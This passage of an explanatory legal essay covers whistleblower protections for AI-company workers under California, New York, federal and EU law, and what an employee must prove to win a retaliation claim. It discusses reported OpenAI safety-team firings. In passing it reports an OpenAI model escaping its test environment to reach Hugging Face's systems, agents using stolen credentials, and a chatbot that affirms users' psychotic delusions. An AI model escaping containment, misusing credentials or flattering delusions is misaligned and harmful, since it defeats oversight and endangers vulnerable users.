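- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's use in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

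Some very large harms fall outside this definition. If a criminal gang directs a model to attack a country's hospitals, the model is acting under human oversight, so the attack does not count, however many people die. LawAI also notes that a model could threaten hundreds of people through separate events without meeting the single-incident requirement.

Ruth's warning about escape fits one of the three routes. If she were a covered employee at a frontier developer, she would still need facts that made the danger foreseeable and specific, such as tests in which the current model had already evaded its monitoring. A general worry about what models might do in a few years would probably not be enough.

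A covered employee may take such a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Like section 1102.5, SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations, even if the danger is imminent.

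### What every employee may report

Employees who are not "covered" still benefit from SB 53. As LawAI explains, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute, which includes a breach of the new duties SB 53 created. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

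| What the employee reasonably believes | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to report a critical safety incident on time | Protected | Protected |
| A large developer did not follow its published framework | Protected | Protected |
| A large developer made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected |
| A legal activity poses a danger that meets the catastrophic threshold | Not protected | Protected |
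| A legal activity poses a smaller danger | Not protected | Not protected |

The duty to follow a published framework may matter more to employees than the protection for reports of danger. An employee who learns that a large developer skipped a test promised in its framework can now report that as a violation without having to estimate how many people might die.

This depends on the framework containing promises that a company can break. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with the Act by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. An employee at such a company will find it harder to identify a breach than an employee at a company that has committed to particular tests. A developer that wants to avoid reports of breaches therefore has a reason to promise less.

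### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. Under section 1107.1, in FindLaw's text, the company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. The quarterly rule could matter a good deal because many safety concerns never get past a product manager. Directors who have received a report will also find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the concern.

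An anonymous report may still be traceable to its author. If only a dozen people qualify as covered employees, and only three of them have seen the test result it describes, their manager can make a good guess at who wrote it. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify the author.

LawAI also found that a covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe this. An employee who sincerely believes this without reasonable cause could use the channel as the Act allows, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the Act if the company fires her.

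All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. From 2027, the state Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes similar duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. Sponsors removed one from an earlier version. Employees can rely on section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which protects most warnings of danger better than SB 53 does because it sets no minimum number of victims and covers employees who don't work in safety.

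In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill that includes whistleblower protections. Like SB 53, it requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights and offer an anonymous internal process, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered broader protection than California's. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee publicised, supporters of the bill wrote that past whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to almost any business that pays people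 for work, so both a nurse who objects to a hospital's diagnostic software and a researcher at OpenAI could use it. The House version, H.R. 3460, has the same ban on retaliation, according to the copy on Congress.wiki.

The bill would protect reports on three subjects:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
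- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The worker would only need to reasonably believe that one of these had occurred. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or to a supervisor or a colleague she reasonably believes has authority to act on it. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

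No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require a worker to go to arbitration before seeking relief. These provisions respond to the complaint in the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies deter current and former employees from going to the federal government.

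The weakest part of the bill is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and a partner think tank proposed removing it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the company failed to respond. The phrase also creates a problem for the first person to notice a danger, who usually tells a manager before the company has had any chance to respond. Because the company has not yet failed to respond, the bill, read literally, might not protect her until she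 complains a second time.

Gitau and colleagues also propose that the bill should:

- cover violations of state AI laws, since a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 would otherwise have no federal protection;
- protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful, and those who help someone else to report;
- cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include staff at outside evaluators such as METR;
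- protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but not if the information is classified;
- treat the withdrawal of a worker's visa sponsorship as a form of retaliation;
- forbid agreements that discourage reporting, in addition to making them unenforceable.

Other proposals would strengthen the rules on proof and remedies, including compensation for lost equity.

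The proposal on outside evaluators would fill a gap that SB 53 also leaves. AI companies rely on outside organisations to test their models, often without paying them. An evaluator may be the first to learn that a company has published only its favourable results, but she does not work for that company. The company can retaliate by ending her organisation's access, which may give her own employer a reason to keep her quiet.

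As of December 2026, no vote on the bill had been reported in either chamber. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's unofficial tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote that the amendment gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote. If the current Congress does not pass the protections before it ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

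### Federal bills that would override state law

A federal law can also override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but supporters of preemption kept trying. The most developed attempt of 2026 is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create federal transparency and auditing duties for frontier developers. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

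The draft's whistleblower section covers employees and contractors, but its definition of an AI violation is limited to violations of federal law. Bullock, who supports federal regulation of frontier AI, calls this a serious defect. He argues that the section adds little, because California and other states already protect employees who report violations. It would add more for contractors, whom California's section 1102.5 leaves out.

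It is unclear whether the draft leaves out dangers, because it also refers to disclosures under a federal statute for government employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A lawyer could argue that the reference extends the same protection to AI workers. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which supports Bullock's narrower reading. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix the problem.

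The draft exempts laws of general applicability and state common law remedies from preemption, so section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and *Tameny* claims should survive. The duties in SB 53 probably would be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum expects preemption to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most.

If those duties were preempted, section 1102.5 would still protect employees who report violations, but they would have fewer state violations to report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) raised this objection in a coalition letter before the draft appeared. The coalition supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but opposes trading it for preemption, because the concerns whistleblowers raised "would no longer be violations of a law". The Obernolte-Trahan draft partly addresses the objection by creating similar federal duties. Employees could report violations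 of these duties under both section 1102.5 and the draft itself.

The greater risk is to SB 53's protection for covered employees who report dangers that break no law, for which the draft contains no clear federal replacement. A court might decide that a rule against retaliation regulates employment, not model development, and let the protection survive. But the rule applies only to frontier developers, and its definitions refer to model development, so a company could reasonably argue that the draft's ban covers the rule.

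### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Some reports about AI qualified before then because the Directive also covers EU rules on data protection, product safety and consumer protection. The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, before the new protection began.

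In the same month, the Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the date of Article 87, but it still matters to whistleblowers because a company cannot infringe a duty that does not yet apply.

The Directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report it to the authorities without telling the company first.

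European law also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She may reveal trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach.

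However, the worker must report a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, not just a danger. The AI Act's broad duties make this requirement less restrictive. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include serious effects on public health and safety. An employee who believes a company has ignored such a risk can therefore report a breach of that duty. The Directive takes effect through national laws, so procedures and remedies differ between countries.

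### How high the threshold should be

Critics of SB 53 think it protects too few warnings and too few people. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion arbitrary and expects companies to fight over every qualifying phrase. LawAI notes that a warning of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, whereas New York's law can cover a warning of significant harm to even one person.

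Luskin also writes that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe it is. Even so, this standard helps whistleblowers less than usual here, because the belief must concern numbers that even experts cannot estimate well. An engineer may have strong evidence that a model can break out of its test environment but no idea whether it would then harm five people or five thousand.

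Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability, left its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. A covered employee who had foreseen exactly this could still have failed to meet the threshold, because nothing suggests that the breach injured anyone or caused a billion dollars in damage. She would have needed grounds to expect much worse harm.

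One argument for narrow protection is that it leads to better-informed reports. LawAI criticizes the limits but accepts that people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of the risks. Employers also worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could send a vague safety warning and make the dismissal legally risky. Another concern for them is that allowing more people to send information to an agency increases the chance that someone will expose training methods worth billions of dollars.

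The concern about trade secrets is a reason to limit who may receive a report and what documents an employee may hand over, but it does little to justify a minimum number of victims. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the Attorney General about a danger to 60 people, but not one who tells her own manager about a danger to 40, even though the manager may already know the company's secrets. California could drop the threshold for internal reports and keep a higher one for reports to outside agencies.

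The worry about weak reports is harder to dismiss, because it applies to internal reports too. But a law can exclude many of them without setting a minimum number of deaths. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. Courts have still rejected some fears, after considering how likely the harm is, how soon it could occur and how serious it would be. Under that standard, the engineer with evidence about the test environment would have a good case, while Ruth's email about a model some years away would probably still fail.

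### A contractor who finds a danger

Omar is a psychologist who reviews chatbot conversations for Ruth's company as a freelance contractor. He notices that some users show signs of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. The chatbot often agrees with their delusions and elaborates on them, and over several weeks some of these users get worse. Omar emails the head of safety. Two weeks later the company ends his contract.

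In California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees, but he might qualify as one. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing a chatbot is arguably part of a chatbot company's usual business, though the state has separate rules for some professionals. Even as an employee, he could not use SB 53's protection for reports of danger, because the harm to these users comes from many separate conversations and does not involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that evades control. He would need to rely on section 1102.5 and report a violation of law, for example that the company lacked the protocol for preventing content about suicide that California requires for companion chatbots.

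Omar would have a much better claim if he worked in New York, because section 740 protects contractors who report a danger to the public. He can identify the users at risk and how the chatbot makes them worse. The company would probably argue that he cannot tell whether the chatbot caused the decline or the users were already getting worse, but he needs only a reasonable belief.

If Omar worked in the company's Dublin office, the Whistleblower Directive would cover him as a self-employed worker, provided that he reported a breach. The AI Act forbids systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to disability in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Omar could argue that this describes a chatbot that feeds the delusions of people with a serious mental illness. The company would reply that agreeing with a user is not exploitation. Omar would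 be protected even if he lost that argument, as long as he had reasonable grounds to believe that the chatbot breached the Act.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would cover him as a contractor, but on Bullock's reading it would protect him only if he reported a violation of federal law. He might have a violation to report if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for people with mental illness, since federal law forbids deceptive advertising.

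The AI Whistleblower Protection Act fits his concern better, because it would cover both contractors and dangers to public health. His difficulty would be that his only email described a danger the company had not yet had time to respond to. If he had written again after the company launched the chatbot unchanged, he could have reported a failure to respond. If the company had added a small warning label in the meantime, it would probably argue that this was an appropriate response.

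## How retaliation is proved

Even when the law protects an employee's concern, she must prove that her employer knew about it, took adverse action against her, and did so because of the concern. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because companies rarely admit to retaliation and, by the time they fire someone, she has often done something else that could explain the firing.

Suppose Lena tests models for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. On day 0 she emails her manager that the company has skipped a biological-risk test promised in its published framework. SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework, so section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects her email. On day 45 she sends a file of test results to an outside evaluator the company has hired. Company rules require the legal department to approve such files first, though some of her colleagues skip this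 step. On day 60 the company fires her for sharing the file.

Lena broke a real rule, and she had also annoyed her manager. Whether she wins depends a good deal on which law she sues under.

### Adverse action

A firing always counts as an adverse action. For lesser treatment, the leading federal case is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard. After she complained that her supervisor had made sexist remarks to her, the railway moved her to harder and dirtier work on the tracks. It later suspended her without pay for 37 days for alleged insubordination, then reinstated her with back pay.

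The US Supreme Court held that both the move and the suspension could be retaliation under Title VII. An action is adverse if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining about discrimination, even if her pay stays the same or the company later restores it. The court excluded petty slights but said context matters. A supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has usually done nothing unlawful, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helps people win promotion may be unlawful.

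California uses a somewhat narrower test for its own laws. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), the state's Supreme Court required that the treatment materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. The court also allowed a worker to combine a series of smaller acts to meet this test, and it counted treatment likely to damage her chances of promotion.

If Lena's manager had only cut off her access to the unreleased model, that would probably have met either test, because she could not evaluate the model without running it. If he had only stopped saying good morning to her, that would have met neither.

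### What the decision-maker knew

A company cannot punish someone for a report that nobody there knows or suspects she made. Lena's manager received her email, but the head of security who recommended firing her and the executive who agreed may never have seen it.

An employee may still have a claim if the person who fired her had no wish to retaliate. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented a hospital technician's absences for army reserve duty accused him of breaking a workplace rule. A human resources executive who did not share their hostility then fired him. The US Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if the supervisors had meant to get him fired and their accusation had led to it. The case concerned a law that protects reservists, but courts have applied the same reasoning to retaliation.

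Lena should therefore find out why anyone looked at her file transfers. If the company's software flags every outgoing file, the discovery had nothing to do with her email. If her manager read the email and then asked security to search her account, the email led to the search that found the breach. In that case, the email helped cause her firing, even if the head of security was entirely honest.

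### But-for cause under Title VII

Title VII would not cover Lena's email about biological tests. If she had instead written that the company's recruiting software marked down women, she would have to prove under Title VII that her email was a but-for cause of the firing, meaning the company would not have fired her without it.

The US Supreme Court adopted this test for Title VII retaliation in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), by five votes to four. Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, complained that a supervisor at the university was biased against him. He arranged to leave the university but keep working at its partner hospital. A senior university doctor objected, and the hospital withdrew its offer. Nassar said the objection was revenge for his complaint, while the university said its agreement with the hospital reserved such posts for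 its own faculty. Under the test, Nassar had to prove that the hospital would have hired him if he had never complained.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, worried about an employee who knows he is about to lose his job for poor performance and makes an unfounded complaint of discrimination to protect himself. He reasoned that an easier test would make it harder for the employer to have that employee's retaliation claim dismissed early. Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that Title VII requires a worker to show only a "motivating factor" to prove discrimination itself. Jurors would now have to apply one test to discrimination and a stricter one to retaliation for complaining about it.

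A but-for cause need not be the only cause. If the company would have warned Lena for the file alone, but fired her because she had also complained, the complaint was a but-for cause. She loses if the company would have fired her for the file anyway.

### Contributing factor in California and under Sarbanes-Oxley

Retaliation is easier for employees to prove under Section 1102.5. Under a companion section, 1102.6, an employee must prove only that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

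For years many courts applied an older method, which the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker presents enough evidence to suggest an unlawful reason, the employer offers a lawful one, and the worker must then show that the employer's reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected this method for section 1102.5 claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not need to. A firing can be unlawful even when the employer's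 stated reason is true, if the report also contributed and the employer cannot prove that it would have fired the worker anyway.

Claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act follow the same two steps. Trevor Murray analysed mortgage securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor soon recommended removing him, and UBS fired him, citing cost cuts. A jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

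In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A whistleblower must show that his report contributed to the decision, but not that anyone bore him ill will. If Lena worked for a listed company and had reported that it was misleading investors about the skipped test, it would not help the company to show that her manager liked her and removed her only because colleagues found her awkward to work with after her email. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the trial judge had told jurors it was enough if his report "tended to affect" the decision.

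The test for a *Tameny* claim, which alleges that a firing violated public policy, falls somewhere between these two. California courts generally ask whether the protected act was a substantial motivating reason for the firing.

### Would the company have fired her anyway?

The defence that an employer would have made the same decision anyway protects companies when an employee who spoke up has also misbehaved. It comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a US Supreme Court case about an Ohio teacher. Fred Doyle told a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers, and the school board then declined to renew his contract. The board cited the call, which the constitution protected, and obscene gestures that Doyle had made at students. The Court held that the board should win if it would have let him go for the gestures alone, because otherwise a weak employee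 could make his job safer by saying something controversial.

Under section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee even if she had not raised concerns. Jurors must find this highly probable, which is a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. Proving only that the company could have fired her is not enough. An at-will employer can fire almost anyone for almost any reason, so the defence would almost always succeed if that were the test.

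| Law | What Lena must prove | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The company would not have fired her without her complaint | Nothing, though it must offer a lawful reason |
| Section 1102.5, and SB 53's protection for reports of danger | Her report contributed to the firing | It would have fired her anyway (clear and convincing evidence) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Her report contributed to the firing | It would have fired her anyway (clear and convincing evidence) |

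Suppose the jurors think it 70% likely that Lena's email played some part in the decision, and 60% likely that the company would have fired her over the file even if she had never sent the email. She loses under Title VII because there is only a 40% chance that the email made the difference. She wins under section 1102.5 or Sarbanes-Oxley because she has shown that the email probably contributed, and a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway is too low for its defence.

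The company's past practice could easily change these numbers. If the company had fired the last four people who sent test results outside without approval, the jurors might think it 95% likely that it would have fired Lena too, and she would lose under all three laws. If those four had received only a reminder, the jurors might put the likelihood at 20%, and she would probably win under all three.

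Employers sometimes meet the higher standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court accepted that the county would have let an employee go for insubordination and dishonesty regardless of what she had reported, and it ended her case without a trial.

### The 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California's SB 497 has created a presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of protected activity. The employer can rebut this presumption. It is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects. SB 53's protection for reports of danger is in a separate chapter that section 98.6 does not list, so an employee who relies only on SB 53 may not get the presumption.

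The company fired Lena on day 60, so she can use the presumption. How much it helps her is less clear, because the statute does not specify what evidence an employer needs to rebut it. If the company only has to offer evidence of a lawful reason, it can point to the file, and Lena must still prove that her email contributed to the firing. The presumption probably helps most when an employee has little evidence besides the dates, since it forces the company to give a reason for the firing. If the company had waited until day 100, she would have lost the presumption but could still have argued that the timing was suspicious.

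Timing alone does not always prove retaliation, however. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a school district transferred an employee soon after she sued it, but her supervisor had mentioned the planned transfer the day before the district received the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held that an employer's decision to go ahead with something it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. In *Arteaga v. Brink's* (2008), an armoured-car company was already investigating a worker over missing money when he told it about pain and numbness from his job, and it fired him days later. A California appeals court held that the timing did not show that the company's stated reason for firing him was a pretext.

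Timing can also be weak evidence of retaliation at AI companies, because a safety researcher may raise concerns every week as part of her job. If some of those concerns are protected reports, almost any date the company could fire her will fall within 90 days of one. Timing is stronger evidence when something else changed at the same time, for example if a manager who had praised her for years began to criticise her the day after a particular report.

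### Telling pretext from a real breach

An employee suing under section 1102.5 no longer has to prove pretext, but proof of pretext is still some of the best evidence she can have. If a company lies about why it fired her, jurors may infer that the real reason was unlawful.

Courts look at whether the company's explanation has changed, whether it enforced the same rule against others, whether it followed its own procedures, and whether anyone wrote the reason down at the time. None of these is conclusive. A company that isn't retaliating may still give a vague reason because its lawyers advise it, or because a detailed accusation might lead to a defamation suit.

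An employer may also be honestly wrong about its reason for firing someone. In *King v. United Parcel Service* (2007), a California appeals court explained that the question is whether the employer genuinely believed its reason, even if that reason was mistaken. If Lena's company fired her because it sincerely but mistakenly believed she had sent the file to a competitor, the mistake would not by itself be retaliation. The company could still be liable if her email played any part in the decision.

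The company's reason for firing a critic may be unrelated to the product. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had criticised its plans for AI erotica. It accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. A court would want to know when a colleague first complained about her, who investigated, and what OpenAI had done about similar complaints against managers who had not criticised a product. If he complained before she objected to the plans, her case would be weaker. She would also have to show that the law protected her objection, for example because she had warned that the feature would break a law on protecting minors. OpenAI could not ignore a discrimination complaint just because the manager named in it had criticised its plans.

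### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang resembles Lena's case, except that the two sides also disagree about whether anyone broke a rule.

Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Balesni both worked on the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials. METR published a detailed report on it in late August, according to ABC News. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

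News of the firings broke on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

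On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, their former colleagues would have to guess what was allowed. They denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had undermined their own work on getting AI companies to agree limits on such models. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

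The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a pretext to end or narrow its work with METR.

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its comments to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

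The researchers each remember a different explanation:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies for the investigation | His instructions on what METR could see, and his messages to METR |
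| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Executives and board members knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | Messages with his managers, and the material he sent |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes | Her requests to IT, the access log and her report to the executive |

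Three people can break different rules, so three different explanations do not necessarily mean that OpenAI kept changing its story. But if the records support Wang, it would be hard to believe that OpenAI fired her only for the email access. The company could still have had another lawful reason, such as a suspected leak.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found that their chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. The three say they never shared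 confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had reason to be nervous about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The company might well have reacted strongly on finding that staff with access to its most valuable designs were talking to an outsider in disappearing messages. Yet many people use such messages for ordinary privacy. The company cannot read what the staff wrote, which is some reason for suspicion but not evidence that they leaked anything. The deleted messages may also have included some that would have cleared them.

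Critics of the firings suspect a different motive. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) note that Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September, less than three weeks before the news of the firings. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. If executives had come to regret that openness, they had a motive to remove the people who defended it. But a company can sincerely want evaluators to have access and still insist that information reach them through approved channels.

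On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. As Constantin reports, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and set a deadline of 13 November. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to answer. These accounts contain no findings by a court or an agency.

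### Could talking to METR be protected?

If the law protected Korbak's communication with METR, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it fired him for it, because that would amount to admitting retaliation. Legal protection matters just as much to Lena, whose company openly says it fired her for sharing the file.

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers reports to private organisations, so lawyers for Korbak or Lena would have to argue that METR, which OpenAI hired to investigate, is in effect part of OpenAI's own investigation. This is sensible as policy, since OpenAI chose METR to find out what went wrong, but the statutes refer to employees with authority to investigate, and METR's staff are not OpenAI's employees.

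A *Tameny* claim might be a better route because it isn't limited to disclosures made to a fixed list of recipients. The claim must rest on a public policy. Lena could cite SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and argue that it favours telling a hired evaluator the truth about a skipped safety test. No reported ruling in a comparable AI case has accepted this argument.

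An employee can also lose protection because of how she gets and shares information. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), an employee who thought the company had denied him promotion because of his age searched his supervisor's office after hours. He found sensitive documents about planned layoffs and showed them to a colleague. A federal appeals court held that the law did not protect these actions, even though he was pursuing a discrimination complaint. Wang, by contrast, says she came across an email by accident and reported it at once.

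All three researchers worked on AI safety, so they have a good argument that they were covered employees under SB 53. If any of them warned a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published framework, or that a model posed a danger SB 53 covers, that warning could be protected activity. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe years of safety work and open disagreement, but they do not say they reported that OpenAI had broken the law.

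Constantin mentions another set of warnings. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to meet the release dates. If either employee was one of the three, that warning would be a much better starting point for a retaliation claim than any message to METR, provided it described a violation or a sufficiently serious danger.

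### What evidence would decide it

If the researchers could identify a protected report, the next question would be which rule OpenAI says they broke. The company calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say it was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". A written policy that predated the messages and forbade their content or the app used to send them would support OpenAI. Its explanation would be much harder to believe if the policy came only afterwards, or if managers had approved similar messages.

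The investigation's trigger and scope would also matter. *The Information* published its article on 1 September, and a company that finds its technical secrets in the press has an obvious reason to look for a leak. Investigating everyone with access to those secrets would look ordinary, but starting with the three people who had argued most for outside scrutiny would look much more like retaliation, unless other evidence pointed to them.

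OpenAI could not justify firing them with anything it learned only after making that decision. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper discovered after dismissing an employee that she had copied confidential financial documents. The US Supreme Court held that this could reduce what she recovered but could not excuse an unlawful firing. If OpenAI checked the phones before it made its decision, as the reports suggest, it can cite what it found there as a reason for the firing, but not a memo that it connected with the researchers only later.

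Finally, a court would compare the three with their colleagues. Korbak cannot have been the only OpenAI employee who talked to METR, and Balesni says executives took part in the cross-company work for which he contacted outsiders. If colleagues who had not raised protected concerns sent the same kind of material through the same kind of app and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researchers anyway. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if the messages contained unreleased model designs and it had fired others for sharing less.

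## Resignations, offers to resign and forced departures

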